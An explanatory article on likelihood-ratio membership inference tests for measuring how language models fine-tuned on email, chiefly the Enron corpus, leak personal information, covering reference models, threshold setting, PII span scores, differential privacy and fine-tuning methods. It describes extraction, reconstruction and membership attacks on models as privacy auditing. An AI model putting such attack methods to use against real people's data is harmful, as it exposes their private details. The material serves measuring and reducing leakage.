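# Likelihood-ratio tests for measuring how language models leak emails and personal information

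## Language models, private email and the Enron corpus

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Training it on a large body of writing captures general patterns of the language, but the model can also retain particular passages. If the writing includes private email, someone who uses the model may obtain a phone number, home address or diagnosis that its owner never meant to publish. A likelihood-ratio test is one way to measure this leakage. It compares the probability the model assigns to a text with the probability a reference model assigns to the same text. Much of the research on email uses messages from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

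### Email as training data

On November 17, 2026, a bankruptcy judge in New York approved the sale of Spirit Airlines' internal records to Google for $10 million. The airline had shut down in May. Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that the records include an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages. Google intends to train AI models on them. Perrigo (2026), in *Why Google Bid $10 Million for a Failed Airline’s Data*, took the bid as a sign of AI companies' growing ambition to automate white-collar work. According to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email*, startups that are closing down can also sell their internal messages, for as much as hundreds of thousands of dollars, because AI developers want examples of how people get work done.

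In October, 121 members of Congress objected to the Spirit sale, warning that a dataset without names and email addresses is not necessarily anonymous, and Google replied that an independent third party would remove or de-identify all personal information before the transfer (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*). Google later agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, to accept a review by an independent assessor, and not to try to reidentify anyone. These terms all concern the data that goes into a model, not whether the finished model leaks any of it. Nobody can find that out by reading the emails, because there are some two hundred times as many as in the standard Enron collection.

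### How a model assigns a probability to an email

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole email is the product of these:

Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Take the message "Please call Dana today", and suppose that each word is one token and that the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.5. (The figures are invented.) The product is 0.0001. For an email of several hundred tokens the product would be absurdly small, so researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying. Three quantities follow:

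- The log-probability is the sum of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, here −9.21.
- The loss is the log-probability with its sign reversed, divided by the number of tokens, here 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to lower the loss on the training texts.
- The perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here 10. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step.

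Half of the −9.21 comes from the name. Grammar and common sense help a model guess "call" or "today", but they help little with guessing whom to call. The same is true of most personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, so some tests use only the PII span, the tokens that spell out one piece of PII. If training raises the probability of "Dana" from 0.01 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the perplexity of the message falls from 10 to about 3.8.

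However, low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a model trained on an email. Any competent model can easily predict "please do not hesitate to contact me", whether or not it trained on the email in question, so the test uses a reference model to correct for this.

Training usually has two stages. Pre-training uses a huge general collection of text, much of it from the public internet. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised collection, such as one firm's mail. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that fine-tunes a public model to suggest the next words of an email, as Google's Smart Compose does, and then opens it to outside users. The users see only the probabilities of the next token, which are enough to compute everything in the list above.

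Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, did this with a more recent model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They fine-tuned it for one pass over nine-tenths of a set of 517,401 Enron emails, keeping each email's subject line and body and cutting long emails off at 1,024 tokens. In their main experiments, they left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, using a low-compute method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

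Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* that the Pile, a public dataset used to pre-train several models, already contains the Enron emails. The stages are therefore less distinct than they seem.

### Three meanings of "leakage"

Researchers use the word "leak" for events of very different severity. The mildest, in most cases, is that someone can tell whether a given text was in the training data of the target model (the model under test). This task is called membership inference. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Someone who infers membership already has the text and learns only that the model trained on it.

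Recovering PII that the attacker did not already have is a different matter. Lukas and colleagues sort such attacks by how much the attacker knows at the start. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training data, has the model generate a lot of text, and collects the names and addresses in it. In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with a gap, such as "John Doe lives in ____, England", and tries to fill it. If the attacker also has a list of candidates, say London and Liverpool, Lukas and colleagues call the attack inference, which is easy to confuse with membership inference.

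Shao and colleagues also distinguish memorization from association. Suppose a training email ends with a sign-off, the name John Doe and his email address. A model has memorized the passage if it produces the address when given the exact sign-off and name. If it can supply the address after the prompt "The email address of John Doe is", it has associated the address with him. Shao and colleagues consider association the greater risk because an attacker doesn't need access to the original email.

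Harm to a person depends on what the information is and who gets it, and does not rise in step with the other two. Lukas and colleagues point out that if a model was trained on notes about cancer patients, a bare name is enough to reveal that someone had cancer, even if the attacker never recovers the note. Membership itself would then be the secret. Enron's mail contains the opposite case. *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (Klimt and Yang, 2004) reports that the largest thread consists of 1,124 virtually identical messages calling on Ken Lay, the company's chairman, to donate the proceeds of his share sales. A model trained on all of them would very probably give the wording a high probability, and a membership test would flag it with confidence, even though the wording of a mass mailing is not secret.

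### The Enron corpus

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, gathered the emails while investigating the manipulation of energy prices in the American West and released them to the public on March 26, 2003. Two days later, Enron filed the first of several motions to remove employees' personal information, including social security numbers, and employees began calling the commission's hotline. On April 7, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2003), the commission decided to temporarily take all the Enron emails off its website and invited requests for permanent removal.

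Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission then spent most of a year reviewing the 124,697 documents that companies and individuals wanted withheld. According to figures in its *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004), the Commission marked 29,085 of them, a little under a quarter, for permanent removal and the rest for re-release. The last batch of documents it withheld contained social security numbers, home telephone numbers, performance evaluations, personal photographs and spam.

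Researchers mostly use an edited version of the Enron corpus. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the data, a group at the research institute SRI repaired it, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University distributes it. According to the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015), this version holds about half a million messages, without attachments, from about 150 users, most of them senior managers. The editors deleted some messages at the request of affected employees. They also replaced invalid email addresses, making up an enron.com address from the recipient's name where they could, so a count of leaked addresses may include some that the editors invented.

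The current version of the Enron corpus dates from May 7, 2015. Cohen no longer distributes the 2004, 2009 and 2011 versions and asks anyone who has one to replace it or make the same changes to their copy (*Enron Email Dataset*, 2015).

Papers give different sizes for the corpus. *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* (Berry, Browne and Signer, 2007) puts the regulator's original posting at 1.5 million emails. The number of mailboxes is given as either 158 or 150 because, according to EnronData's *CALO Enron Email Dataset*, the editors found that eight were misspelled duplicates of others.

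| Messages | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | the regulator's original posting | Berry and colleagues |
| 619,446 | the research corpus in 2004, before cleaning | Klimt and Yang |
| 517,431 | Cohen's edition, as of 2007 | Berry and colleagues |
| 517,401 | the set that Google's researchers divided for training and testing | Mitchell and colleagues |
| 200,399 | the 2004 corpus without computer-generated folders, many of them full of duplicates | Klimt and Yang |

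Removing such folders cut the collection from 619,446 emails to 200,399. Even in the cleaned version, about 62% of the emails belong to threads, which Klimt and Yang define as messages among the same people with the same words in the subject line. A random split of the corpus can therefore easily put an email in the training set and a near copy of it among the supposed non-members.

Sensitive material also survived the regulator's review. In 2013, EDRM, a standards body for handling electronic evidence, republished its edition of the emails after the software company Nuix found more than 10,000 items with private data in it (EDRM, 2013). Of these, 572 contained social security or other national identity numbers, covering thousands of people, and 532 dealt with medical, legal or similarly personal matters. Some of the worst items were spreadsheets of staff details. Cohen's edition has no attachments,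 so it probably contains less private data than these counts suggest, but the counts don't show how much less.

The corpus is attractive because it is real mail that was once private and is now public. Cohen knew of no other substantial public collection of real email, and attributed this to privacy concerns. Mitchell and colleagues chose it as a rare public dataset that was originally sensitive. Some studies use other text as well. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) counts leaked email addresses, phone numbers and names on both Enron and the TREC corpus, which comes from mailing lists. Lukas and colleagues use court cases and reviews of healthcare facilities alongside Enron's mail. Other researchers use student essays in which annotators have marked the PII. On a large unmarked corpus, researchers must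 rely on software to find the PII, and the software misses some. Lukas and colleagues cite a tagger that caught 97% of names in clinical records but only 80% of care unit numbers.

### How researchers score a test

A membership test gives each text a score, and the researcher checks whether members score higher than non-members. Researchers usually summarize the result with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every member scores above every non-member.

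A test with an AUC near 0.5 can still identify some members reliably, and those are the cases that matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 members score above every non-member, while the other 950 are indistinguishable from non-members. The AUC is 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet the test can pick out those 50 emails with no false alarms. Many papers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of members the test detects when its threshold is set to wrongly flag, say, 1% of non-members. In this example, the share is about 6%, six times what guessing would achieve. Mitchell and colleagues report it at false-positive rates of 1% and 10%. They score 3,000 texts that were used in training and 3,000 that were not, so a 1% rate means about 30 false alarms.

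### Differential privacy

Tests of this kind measure leakage after the fact. Differential privacy is a guarantee that developers build into the training: it limits how much any one record can change the resulting model. The common method, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each example on every update of the parameters and then adds random noise. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outcomes of training. The training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

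Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If O is the set of outcomes in which a membership test flags a given email, the definition limits the chance of flagging it when the model trained on it to at most e^ε times the chance when the model did not, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can have a true-positive rate much above 2.7%. With ε = 8, a value that Lukas and colleagues use, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the formula allows any true-positive rate at that false-positive rate. Researchers therefore have to measure how much protection such a model has in practice. Lukas and colleagues found that sentence-level differential privacy greatly reduced PII leakage, but that about 3% of PII sequences still leaked.

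The problem is partly how a record is defined. Lukas and colleagues point out that differential privacy hides who contributed the data but doesn't account for whom the data is about. If ten colleagues each mention the same home address in an email, the address is in ten records, and the privacy bound for all ten together loosens from ε to 10ε.

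## How the likelihood-ratio test works

Differential privacy limits how well any membership test can do against a model, and statistical theory identifies the best test. The likelihood-ratio tests that researchers run on email take their name from that theory but compute something simpler.

### The two hypotheses and the Neyman-Pearson lemma

For any one email there are two hypotheses:

- H_out: the email was not in the target's training data.
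- H_in: the email was in the target's training data.

A test can wrongly flag a non-member or miss a member. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), gives the best way to trade one error against the other. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, apply it to membership inference with the ratio

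Λ = p(observed model | H_in) / p(observed model | H_out)

The researcher accepts H_in if Λ exceeds a threshold chosen to give a tolerable false-positive rate. No other test with that false-positive rate detects a larger share of members.

For a given limit on the false-positive rate, the best test accepts H_in, the hypothesis that the email is in the training data, on the training results with the highest likelihood ratios. It adds results in descending order of ratio until it reaches the limit. As an invented example, suppose one result occurs 10% of the time if the email is in the data and 1% of the time if it isn't. Accepting H_in on this result adds ten percentage points to the true-positive rate and one to the false-positive rate. Another result occurs 30% of the time with the email and 15% without it, so accepting H_in on that result adds only two points of true positives for each point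 of false positives.

### What the lemma requires

Λ is a ratio of two probabilities of the target model, not of the email. The numerator is the probability that training would produce this particular model given that the email was in the data, and the denominator is the same probability given that it wasn't.

These probabilities exist only if something about training is random. The lemma covers simple hypotheses, which fix the probability of every possible observation (*Neyman-Pearson lemma* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics). "The email was not in the training data" doesn't do that on its own, because it leaves open what was there instead. Carlini and colleagues therefore imagine that someone repeatedly draws the rest of the training data at random from the same source and trains a model on it. The models trained with the email form one distribution, and those trained without it form another.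 Within each distribution, the models vary because of the choice of other emails and any chance element in the training itself, such as the order of the examples. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, describe H_out in finer detail, as a collection of possible worlds in each of which some other random text took the email's place.

Nobody can compute Λ for a language model, because that would require knowing how often training produces one exact setting of billions of parameters. Carlini and colleagues call the calculation intractable and instead use a single number, the model's loss on the text in question. The lemma still applies to the loss, but only if one knows its distribution under each hypothesis. Researchers can estimate these distributions by training many models with and without the text, or by using methods that need less computation,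 such as the kind *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes.

A single loss contains much less information than a whole model, and a test can only be the best among tests that use the same information. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, analyze this effect for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. An attacker who sees the probability of every category can generally do better than one who sees only the probability of the correct category.

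### What researchers compute instead

The usual test on email takes one target and one reference model and subtracts:

score(x) = log Pr_target(x) − log Pr_reference(x)

The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the score is also a sum. Each token contributes the difference between its log-probabilities under the target and the reference. Researchers often divide the score by the number of tokens to compare long emails with short ones. With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats. A total score of one nat means the text is about 2.7 times as probable under the target as under the reference.

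This likelihood ratio compares two probabilities of a text, whereas Λ compares two probabilities of a model. Taken literally, the lemma makes it the best test of a different question, whether the target or the reference wrote the text. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) makes this connection explicit. The lemma applies directly to deciding whether a person or a model wrote an essay, and the best test compares the essay's probability under the model with its probability in human writing generally.

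Koike and colleagues also prove that the same ratio is the best membership test, but only under strong assumptions. The reference has to be the true distribution of human text. The target needs unlimited capacity and must fit its training data perfectly, so that the probability it gives to a text equals the share of the training set that consists of that text. The proof then comes down to counting copies. Let N be the number of training texts, q the true probability of the text x, and k the number of times x occurs in the training set. Under H_out, all k copies got there by chance, and k follows a binomial distribution with N draws. Under H_in, one copy is certain and only the other N − 1 draws are random. Dividing the second probability of k by the first leaves

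k / (Nq) = (k/N) / q

This is the target's probability for x divided by the true one.

A model that met these assumptions would be useless for writing email, because it would give zero probability to any message outside its training set. The test would also hardly need a reference, since any probability above zero would mean that the text was in the training set, and the only remaining doubt would be whether someone else had contributed an identical copy. Real models give some probability to texts they have never seen, which is why membership is hard to infer. Koike and colleagues note that language models typically go through their data only once, and that other scores may then beat this one. In their experiments, the best score on both tasks was Binoculars, a method designed to detect machine-written text.

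Zarifzadeh and colleagues offer a better justification for dividing by a reference. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the observed model given that x was in its data is proportional to Pr(x | model) / Pr(x). The denominator is the average probability that x receives across all the models the same training procedure could have produced, with or without x in their data. Replacing this average with the probability from a single model gives the two-model score. This is a reasonable approximation, but the lemma does not guarantee that it is the best.

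The two-model test mainly loses information about how widely a text's scores vary among models that never trained on it. Suppose two emails both score 0.3 nats per token. Models that never trained on the first email would score between 0.2 and 0.4 on it, perhaps because their data contained a dozen similar messages. On the second email, such models would score between −0.05 and 0.05. The second score is therefore strong evidence of training and the first is almost none, but the two-model test treats them alike. Texts probably differ in this way, since images do. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of the same collection. They found that some images have a low loss even when the model did not train on them, and that training lowers the loss much further for some images than for others.

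The same researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on half of a set of one million sentences, going over that half 20 times, and then tried to tell which sentences the model had been trained on.

| Score | Members detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Members detected at a 0.001% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.1% | 0.00% |
| Loss compared with the average loss of models that did not train on the sentence | 1.1% | 0.02% |
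| Estimate of the full ratio for the loss | 1.4% | 0.09% |

At the first rate, simple subtraction achieves most of what the fuller test does, but at the stricter rate it finds roughly a quarter as many members as the fuller test. Subtraction in this experiment also used an average over many reference models, so a test with a single reference model would probably do somewhat worse.

Claims that a practical score is optimal therefore need careful reading. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to a score based on the tokens that the target model predicts worst, assuming that higher scores are stronger evidence of membership. If that assumption holds, the lemma shows that a simple cutoff is the best way to use that score, but it doesn't rule out a better score.

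### Setting the threshold and reporting the result

A researcher who controls the training of the target can run the test in four steps:

1. Set aside some emails at random before training, so that the target never trains on them.
2. Compute the score of each of these held-out emails, and of a sample of the emails used in training.
3. Choose a false-positive rate and find the threshold that only this share of the held-out emails exceeds.
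4. Report the share of members that score above the threshold.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for the third step. For N held-out texts and a chosen rate α, K is α × (N + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the K-th highest held-out score, and a text passes only if it scores strictly above it. With the 3,000 held-out emails that Mitchell and colleagues used, a rate of 1% gives K = 30, so the threshold is the 30th-highest score. A new email that was not in the training data and comes from the same source as the held-out ones then has at most a 30 in 3,001 chance of passing.

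The rule also limits how strict a test can be. The highest possible threshold is the highest held-out score, which corresponds to a rate of 1/(N + 1). With 3,000 held-out emails, that is about 0.03%. Certifying a rate of 0.01% takes at least 9,999 held-out emails, however high the members score. Researchers sometimes estimate lower rates from the tail of a bell curve fitted to the scores, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the accuracy of these estimates depends on the fit. A smaller problem can arise in calculating the p-value, the probability that a non-member would score at least as high as the text under test. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, use the share of held-out texts that look at least as much like members as the tested text. If none do, the p-value is zero, which wrongly implies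 that a false alarm is impossible. Cooper and colleagues count the tested text along with the others, so their p-value never falls below 1/(N + 1).

The threshold comes from real held-out scores, so the false-positive rate stays at the level the researcher chose even if the score isn't optimal. This holds provided that the held-out emails are comparable to the ones under test and the reference model trained on neither. A poor reference model does make the test miss more emails that were in the training data, so failing to detect an email is weak evidence that the model didn't train on it. Cooper and colleagues stress that a text below the threshold may still be in the training data, and that the model may even have memorized it.

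The rate also applies to one email at a time and does not limit the share of flagged emails that are false alarms. In a collection of 100,000 emails, of which 1,000 were in the training data, a test that detects 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 200 members and 990 non-members.

Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the test on ClinicalBERT, a model trained on the medical records of 46,520 hospital patients. Their reference was a similar model trained on biomedical papers. (They subtract in the opposite direction, so in their paper a low value points to membership.) ClinicalBERT fills in blanks instead of predicting the next word, so it doesn't directly give a probability for a whole text. The researchers therefore hid a random 15% of the tokens, added up the log-probabilities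 of the hidden ones, and averaged over several random choices. The result differs from a true log-probability by an unknown constant, which is the same for every text and so doesn't affect their ranking. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the test detected 79.2% of members, and the AUC was 0.90.

### Why the score needs a reference

In the same experiment, the target's loss alone detected 15.6% of members at the same false-positive rate, with an AUC of 0.66. Loss alone misses most members because texts differ so much in difficulty. A stock phrase is easy for any model, while a list of pipeline part numbers has a high loss even under a model trained on it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the target assigns the stock phrase an average log-likelihood of −0.5 nats per token and the list −5.0, while a reference model assigns them −0.5 and −6.5. Judged by loss, the stock phrase looks far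 more like a member. The likelihood-ratio scores are 0 for the phrase and 1.5 for the list, so the test ranks the list as the more likely member.

Loss is better at identifying texts that were not in the training data than texts that were. Carlini and colleagues tested an image classifier and looked at the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which a loss-based test rates most likely to be members of the training set. Only 48% were members, slightly worse than a coin toss. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members.

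Training a suitable reference model can take a lot of compute, so researchers have devised other scores that use only the target model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) and Chang and colleagues describe the common ones. The scores in the table are signed so that a higher value always indicates membership.

| Score | How to compute it from the target | What it adjusts for |
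|---|---|---|
| Loss | average log-probability of the tokens | nothing |
| Compression-adjusted loss | log-probability divided by the size of the text after compression with the program zlib | repetition within the text |
| Min-K% | average log-probability of the least likely *k*% of tokens | easy tokens, which reveal little |
| Min-K%++ | the same, after rescaling each token by the mean and spread of log-probabilities at its position | how open the choice was at that position |
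| Neighbourhood | log-probability minus the average for slightly altered copies of the text | how predictable similar wording is |

Each adjustment substitutes for a reference model, and each is cruder. Zlib shortens a text by finding strings that recur within it, so it can correct for a message that repeats "I love you" forty times. But it barely shortens a stock phrase that occurs once, however many other emails contain it. Min-K% assumes that a text outside the training data will probably contain a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, observe that this makes it a detector of non-members, and less suitable where false alarms must be rare. The neighbourhood score takes about 101 passes through the model for each text, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models*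 (2026), while a likelihood-ratio score takes one pass through each of two models.

Cooper and colleagues question whether a reference model is necessary. They argue that if a stock phrase is easy to predict, comparable held-out texts will contain equally predictable phrases, which will raise the threshold. They also show that a model can reproduce short passages it was not trained on. OLMo 2, whose training corpus is public, reproduced the next 10 tokens of Wikipedia passages about a quarter as often when it had not trained on them as when it had. Setting the threshold from held-out texts controls false alarms from predictable text, but it can't recover the training texts that a crude score misses. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared scores with and without a reference model, setting both thresholds from held-out records at the same false-positive rate, and the reference still raised detection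 fivefold.

### Scoring only the personal detail

A score for a whole email counts every token equally, and most of them are of no interest to anyone. To measure leakage of one address or phone number, a researcher can add up the score over the PII span alone:

span score = Σ [log Pr_target(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) − log Pr_reference(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)], for the positions t inside the span

Both models still process the email from the beginning, because the probability of an address depends on the words before it. The researcher then discards the terms outside the span. If the two models divide text into tokens differently, the researcher can compare their totals for the span but not their values for individual tokens.

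Chang and colleagues argue that memorization shows most where the preceding text leaves the next token open, because a model can predict other tokens without having memorized them. Names and numbers are often hard to predict from context, so there is good reason to expect a signal there. The evidence is mixed. Tao and Shokri computed a score for every token and found that in news articles, the names of people and of artworks had the highest averages. In a synthetic dataset with marked personal details, the private tokens scored slightly lower on average than the others. Two of the ten texts with the highest overall scores contained no private tokens, so a high score for a text is a poor guide to whether the model has memorized anything private in it.

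How much the reference adds depends on the type of detail. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) points out that for random digits, an ideal reference would give every digit the same probability. If each digit of a ten-digit phone number is one token, the reference's log-probability is always about −23 nats. Subtracting the same number from every score changes nothing, so the target's probability alone works just as well. The reference adds more for email addresses, because a model that has just processed the name Jane Doe can make a good guess at jane.doe@enron.com without having trained on it.

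Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, compare a personal detail with alternatives instead of using a second model. They take a sentence from the training data, replace one personal detail with another of the same type, and test how well a score distinguishes the original from the altered version. On Pythia models of five sizes, after one pass of training, four existing whole-text scores had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.54, close to guessing. Their own score compares the probability of the true detail with the average probability of five alternatives in the same sentence. On the one-billion-parameter model, this score had an AUC of 0.57 with their mixed set of alternatives, and 0.62 when they scored the words after the detail instead, so a score that stops at the end of the detail can miss part of the evidence. Comparing alternatives can also mislead, because after the name Jane Doe,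 almost any model will give jane.doe@enron.com a higher probability than five random addresses, even if it wasn't trained on that address.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a 100-token email contains a six-token email address. The whole email has an average log-probability of −2.9 nats per token under the target model and −3.2 under the reference model. For the address alone, the averages are −1.0 under the target and −3.5 under the reference. The threshold for whole emails, at a false-positive rate of 1%, is 0.35 nats per token.

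| Part of the email | Tokens | Log-probability, target | Log-probability, reference | Score | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 6 | −6 | −21 | 15 | 2.50 |
| Everything else | 94 | −284 | −299 | 15 | 0.16 |
| Whole email | 100 | −290 | −320 | 30 | 0.30 |

The email scores 0.30, which is below the threshold, so the test classifies it as a non-member. However, the address accounts for half of the total but only 6% of the tokens. The reference model gives the address a probability of about one in 1.3 billion, while the target model gives it about one in 400.

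In such a case, the email's length alone can determine the result. If the same address appeared in a 50-token email and the other 44 tokens scored 0.16 each, the average would be 0.44 and the test would flag the email. Min-K% would not help with either version, because it uses only the least likely tokens, and the address is no longer among them now that the target model predicts it well.

The example also shows that the score differs greatly from the lemma's ratio. If 30 nats were the logarithm of Λ, the observed model would be about ten trillion times as probable with the email in its training data as without it, and any sensible threshold would classify the email as training data. In the example, however, more than 1% of held-out emails score higher per token.

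The researcher cannot compare the address's 2.5 nats per token with the threshold of 0.35. An average over six tokens varies much more than an average over a hundred, and a target fine-tuned on Enron's mail will have learned that addresses often end in enron.com, which raises the score of addresses it never trained on. The address needs a separate threshold, set from the scores of addresses in held-out emails. If only 1% of those scores exceed 2.0, a threshold of 2.0 flags the address at a 1% false-positive rate, the same rate at which the test cleared the email.

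## The view that the public base model is a good enough reference

The worked example assumed the researcher already had a reference model. The easiest to get is the base-model reference, the public pre-trained model that the developer fine-tuned to make the target, because the researcher only has to download it. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, call it both the most principled choice and the practical one, because it best isolates what the target memorized during fine-tuning.

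Fine-tuning starts from the base model, so the score is the change that fine-tuning made to an email's log-probability. If a firm fine-tunes Gemma 3 on its mail and an email's probability doesn't change, that email scores zero, whether its wording is ordinary or strange. The two models also divide text into the same tokens, so a researcher can compare them token by token. Critics object that the score counts ordinary learning as leakage, since fine-tuning on Enron's mail makes every Enron email more probable. But the held-out emails that set the threshold also become more probable, so the learning that all emails share cancels out.

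The base-model reference can miss leaks that come from pre-training. The Pile contains the Enron emails, so a model pre-trained on it may already give an employee's address a high probability. Fine-tuning may then raise that probability very little, and the address scores near zero even if anyone can get the model to produce it. That score is right for a firm that wants to know what its own fine-tuning exposed, but it doesn't measure the employee's overall risk.

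### Medical notes: what loss alone had missed

Before 2022, researchers who tested masked language models (the kind that fill in blanks) for leakage of medical notes relied on the target model's loss. Some of their results were inconclusive, and others led them to conclude that these models memorize very little and are more private than models that generate text. Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that the test was at fault. The fivefold gain in detection on ClinicalBERT was at a 10% false-positive rate. The gap was much wider at 1%, where loss alone detected 1.1% of members, about what guessing would achieve, and the ratio detected 60.4%.

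The reference model behind these figures was trained on biomedical papers, which resemble medical notes, so the figures alone don't support using a general public model. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the standard public version of BERT, which was trained on general text.

| Score | AUC | Members detected at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.66 | 15.6% |
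| Ratio, general BERT as reference | 0.88 | 71.5% |
| Ratio, biomedical BERT as reference | 0.90 | 79.2% |

The general model provides almost nine-tenths of the improvement in detection. Mireshghallah and colleagues still prefer a reference from a similar field because, they argue, a model with little exposure to medical language scores easy and difficult notes about the same. But the table gives anyone without such a reference good reason to use the public general model.

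Their experiment with names is also relevant to email. They tested a version of ClinicalBERT whose developers had put the patient's name at the start of every training text. Detection by loss fell to 7.8%, because names are hard to predict and so raised the loss on members. Detection by the ratio rose to 91.3%, because the names were far less probable under the reference than under the target. The second figure probably overstates the effect, because the non-members had no names in front, and some of the rise may come from the target having learned to expect a name at the start of a text.

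The researchers also pooled all of a patient's notes into one score, as one might pool an employee's mailbox. At a 10% false-positive rate, the pooled ratio detected every sampled patient whose notes were in the training data, while pooled loss detected about half. When applied to single notes, the test was more likely to detect those with many symbols, such as asterisks and hyphens, but the number of digits in a note did not predict whether the test would detect it.

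### Comparing ways of fine-tuning

Later in 2022, the same lead researcher and a partly different team used the ratio to test which fine-tuning methods leak most. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on 7,180 Enron emails, 36,718 Wikipedia texts and 42,068 texts from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus in language research. They used the original GPT-2 as the reference and set the threshold so that the test flagged at most 10% of the validation texts, which the fine-tuned model had not trained on.

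They compared four ways of fine-tuning:

- Full fine-tuning changes all 124.4 million parameters.
- Head-only fine-tuning changes the 38.6 million parameters of the last layer, which converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token.
- Large adapters are added modules with 7.1 million parameters in total. The original parameters stay as they are.
- Small adapters work the same way, with 0.9 million parameters.

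The researchers trained each model for 20 passes through its training texts at each of three learning rates, which set how much each training step adjusts the parameters. After every pass, they recorded the share of members detected and the validation perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts texts it hasn't trained on. They ran everything three times and averaged the results.

The researchers plotted detection against validation perplexity and saw three phases. At first the model gets better at predicting new text, and detection rises too. Then validation perplexity levels off while detection keeps rising. In the last phase validation perplexity gets worse, the usual sign of overfitting. The researchers set the boundaries at noticeable changes in the curves rather than by a strict rule, but the middle phase appeared with every method and on every dataset.

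The middle phase can arise from details such as a supplier's phone number in one training email. Another pass over that email can make the number more probable without making the model's predictions for any other email better or worse. The likelihood-ratio score registers this change, but validation perplexity doesn't, because it measures only what carries over to other texts. Mireshghallah and colleagues advise stopping early in this phase, while validation perplexity is flat, since later passes add leakage and no benefit. A developer who watches only validation perplexity might think it harmless to stop anywhere in the phase.

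To compare the methods fairly, the researchers chose Wikipedia models whose validation perplexities were as close as possible. They also included models in which they fine-tuned only one of GPT-2's 12 blocks, the layers between the input and the head.

| What fine-tuning changed | Parameters (millions) | Validation perplexity | Members detected at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 38.6 | 23.9 | 81.6% |
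| Everything | 124.4 | 23.1 | 19.2% |
| One block | 7.1 | 23.4–24.4 | 20.8–22.6% |
| Large adapters | 7.1 | 23.6 | 16.8% |
| Small adapters | 0.9 | 21.8 | 15.2% |

Head-only fine-tuning changes less than a third as many parameters as full fine-tuning, yet the test detected over four times as many members. The researchers suspect that both the number of parameters and their position next to the output are responsible. Extra training passes may be a simpler part of the explanation. The researchers report that head-only models improved more slowly, so a head-only model may have needed more passes over each text than a fully fine-tuned model with the same perplexity.

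For the Enron emails, the paper plots the detection rates but doesn't list them. It describes head-only fine-tuning as an outlier with extremely high leakage on all three datasets. The researchers also planted a number in the training data and measured how easily an attacker could recover it. On Enron, the score was about 10.8 for head-only fine-tuning and under 1.5 for full fine-tuning. A score of 20 means an attacker can reliably recover the number.

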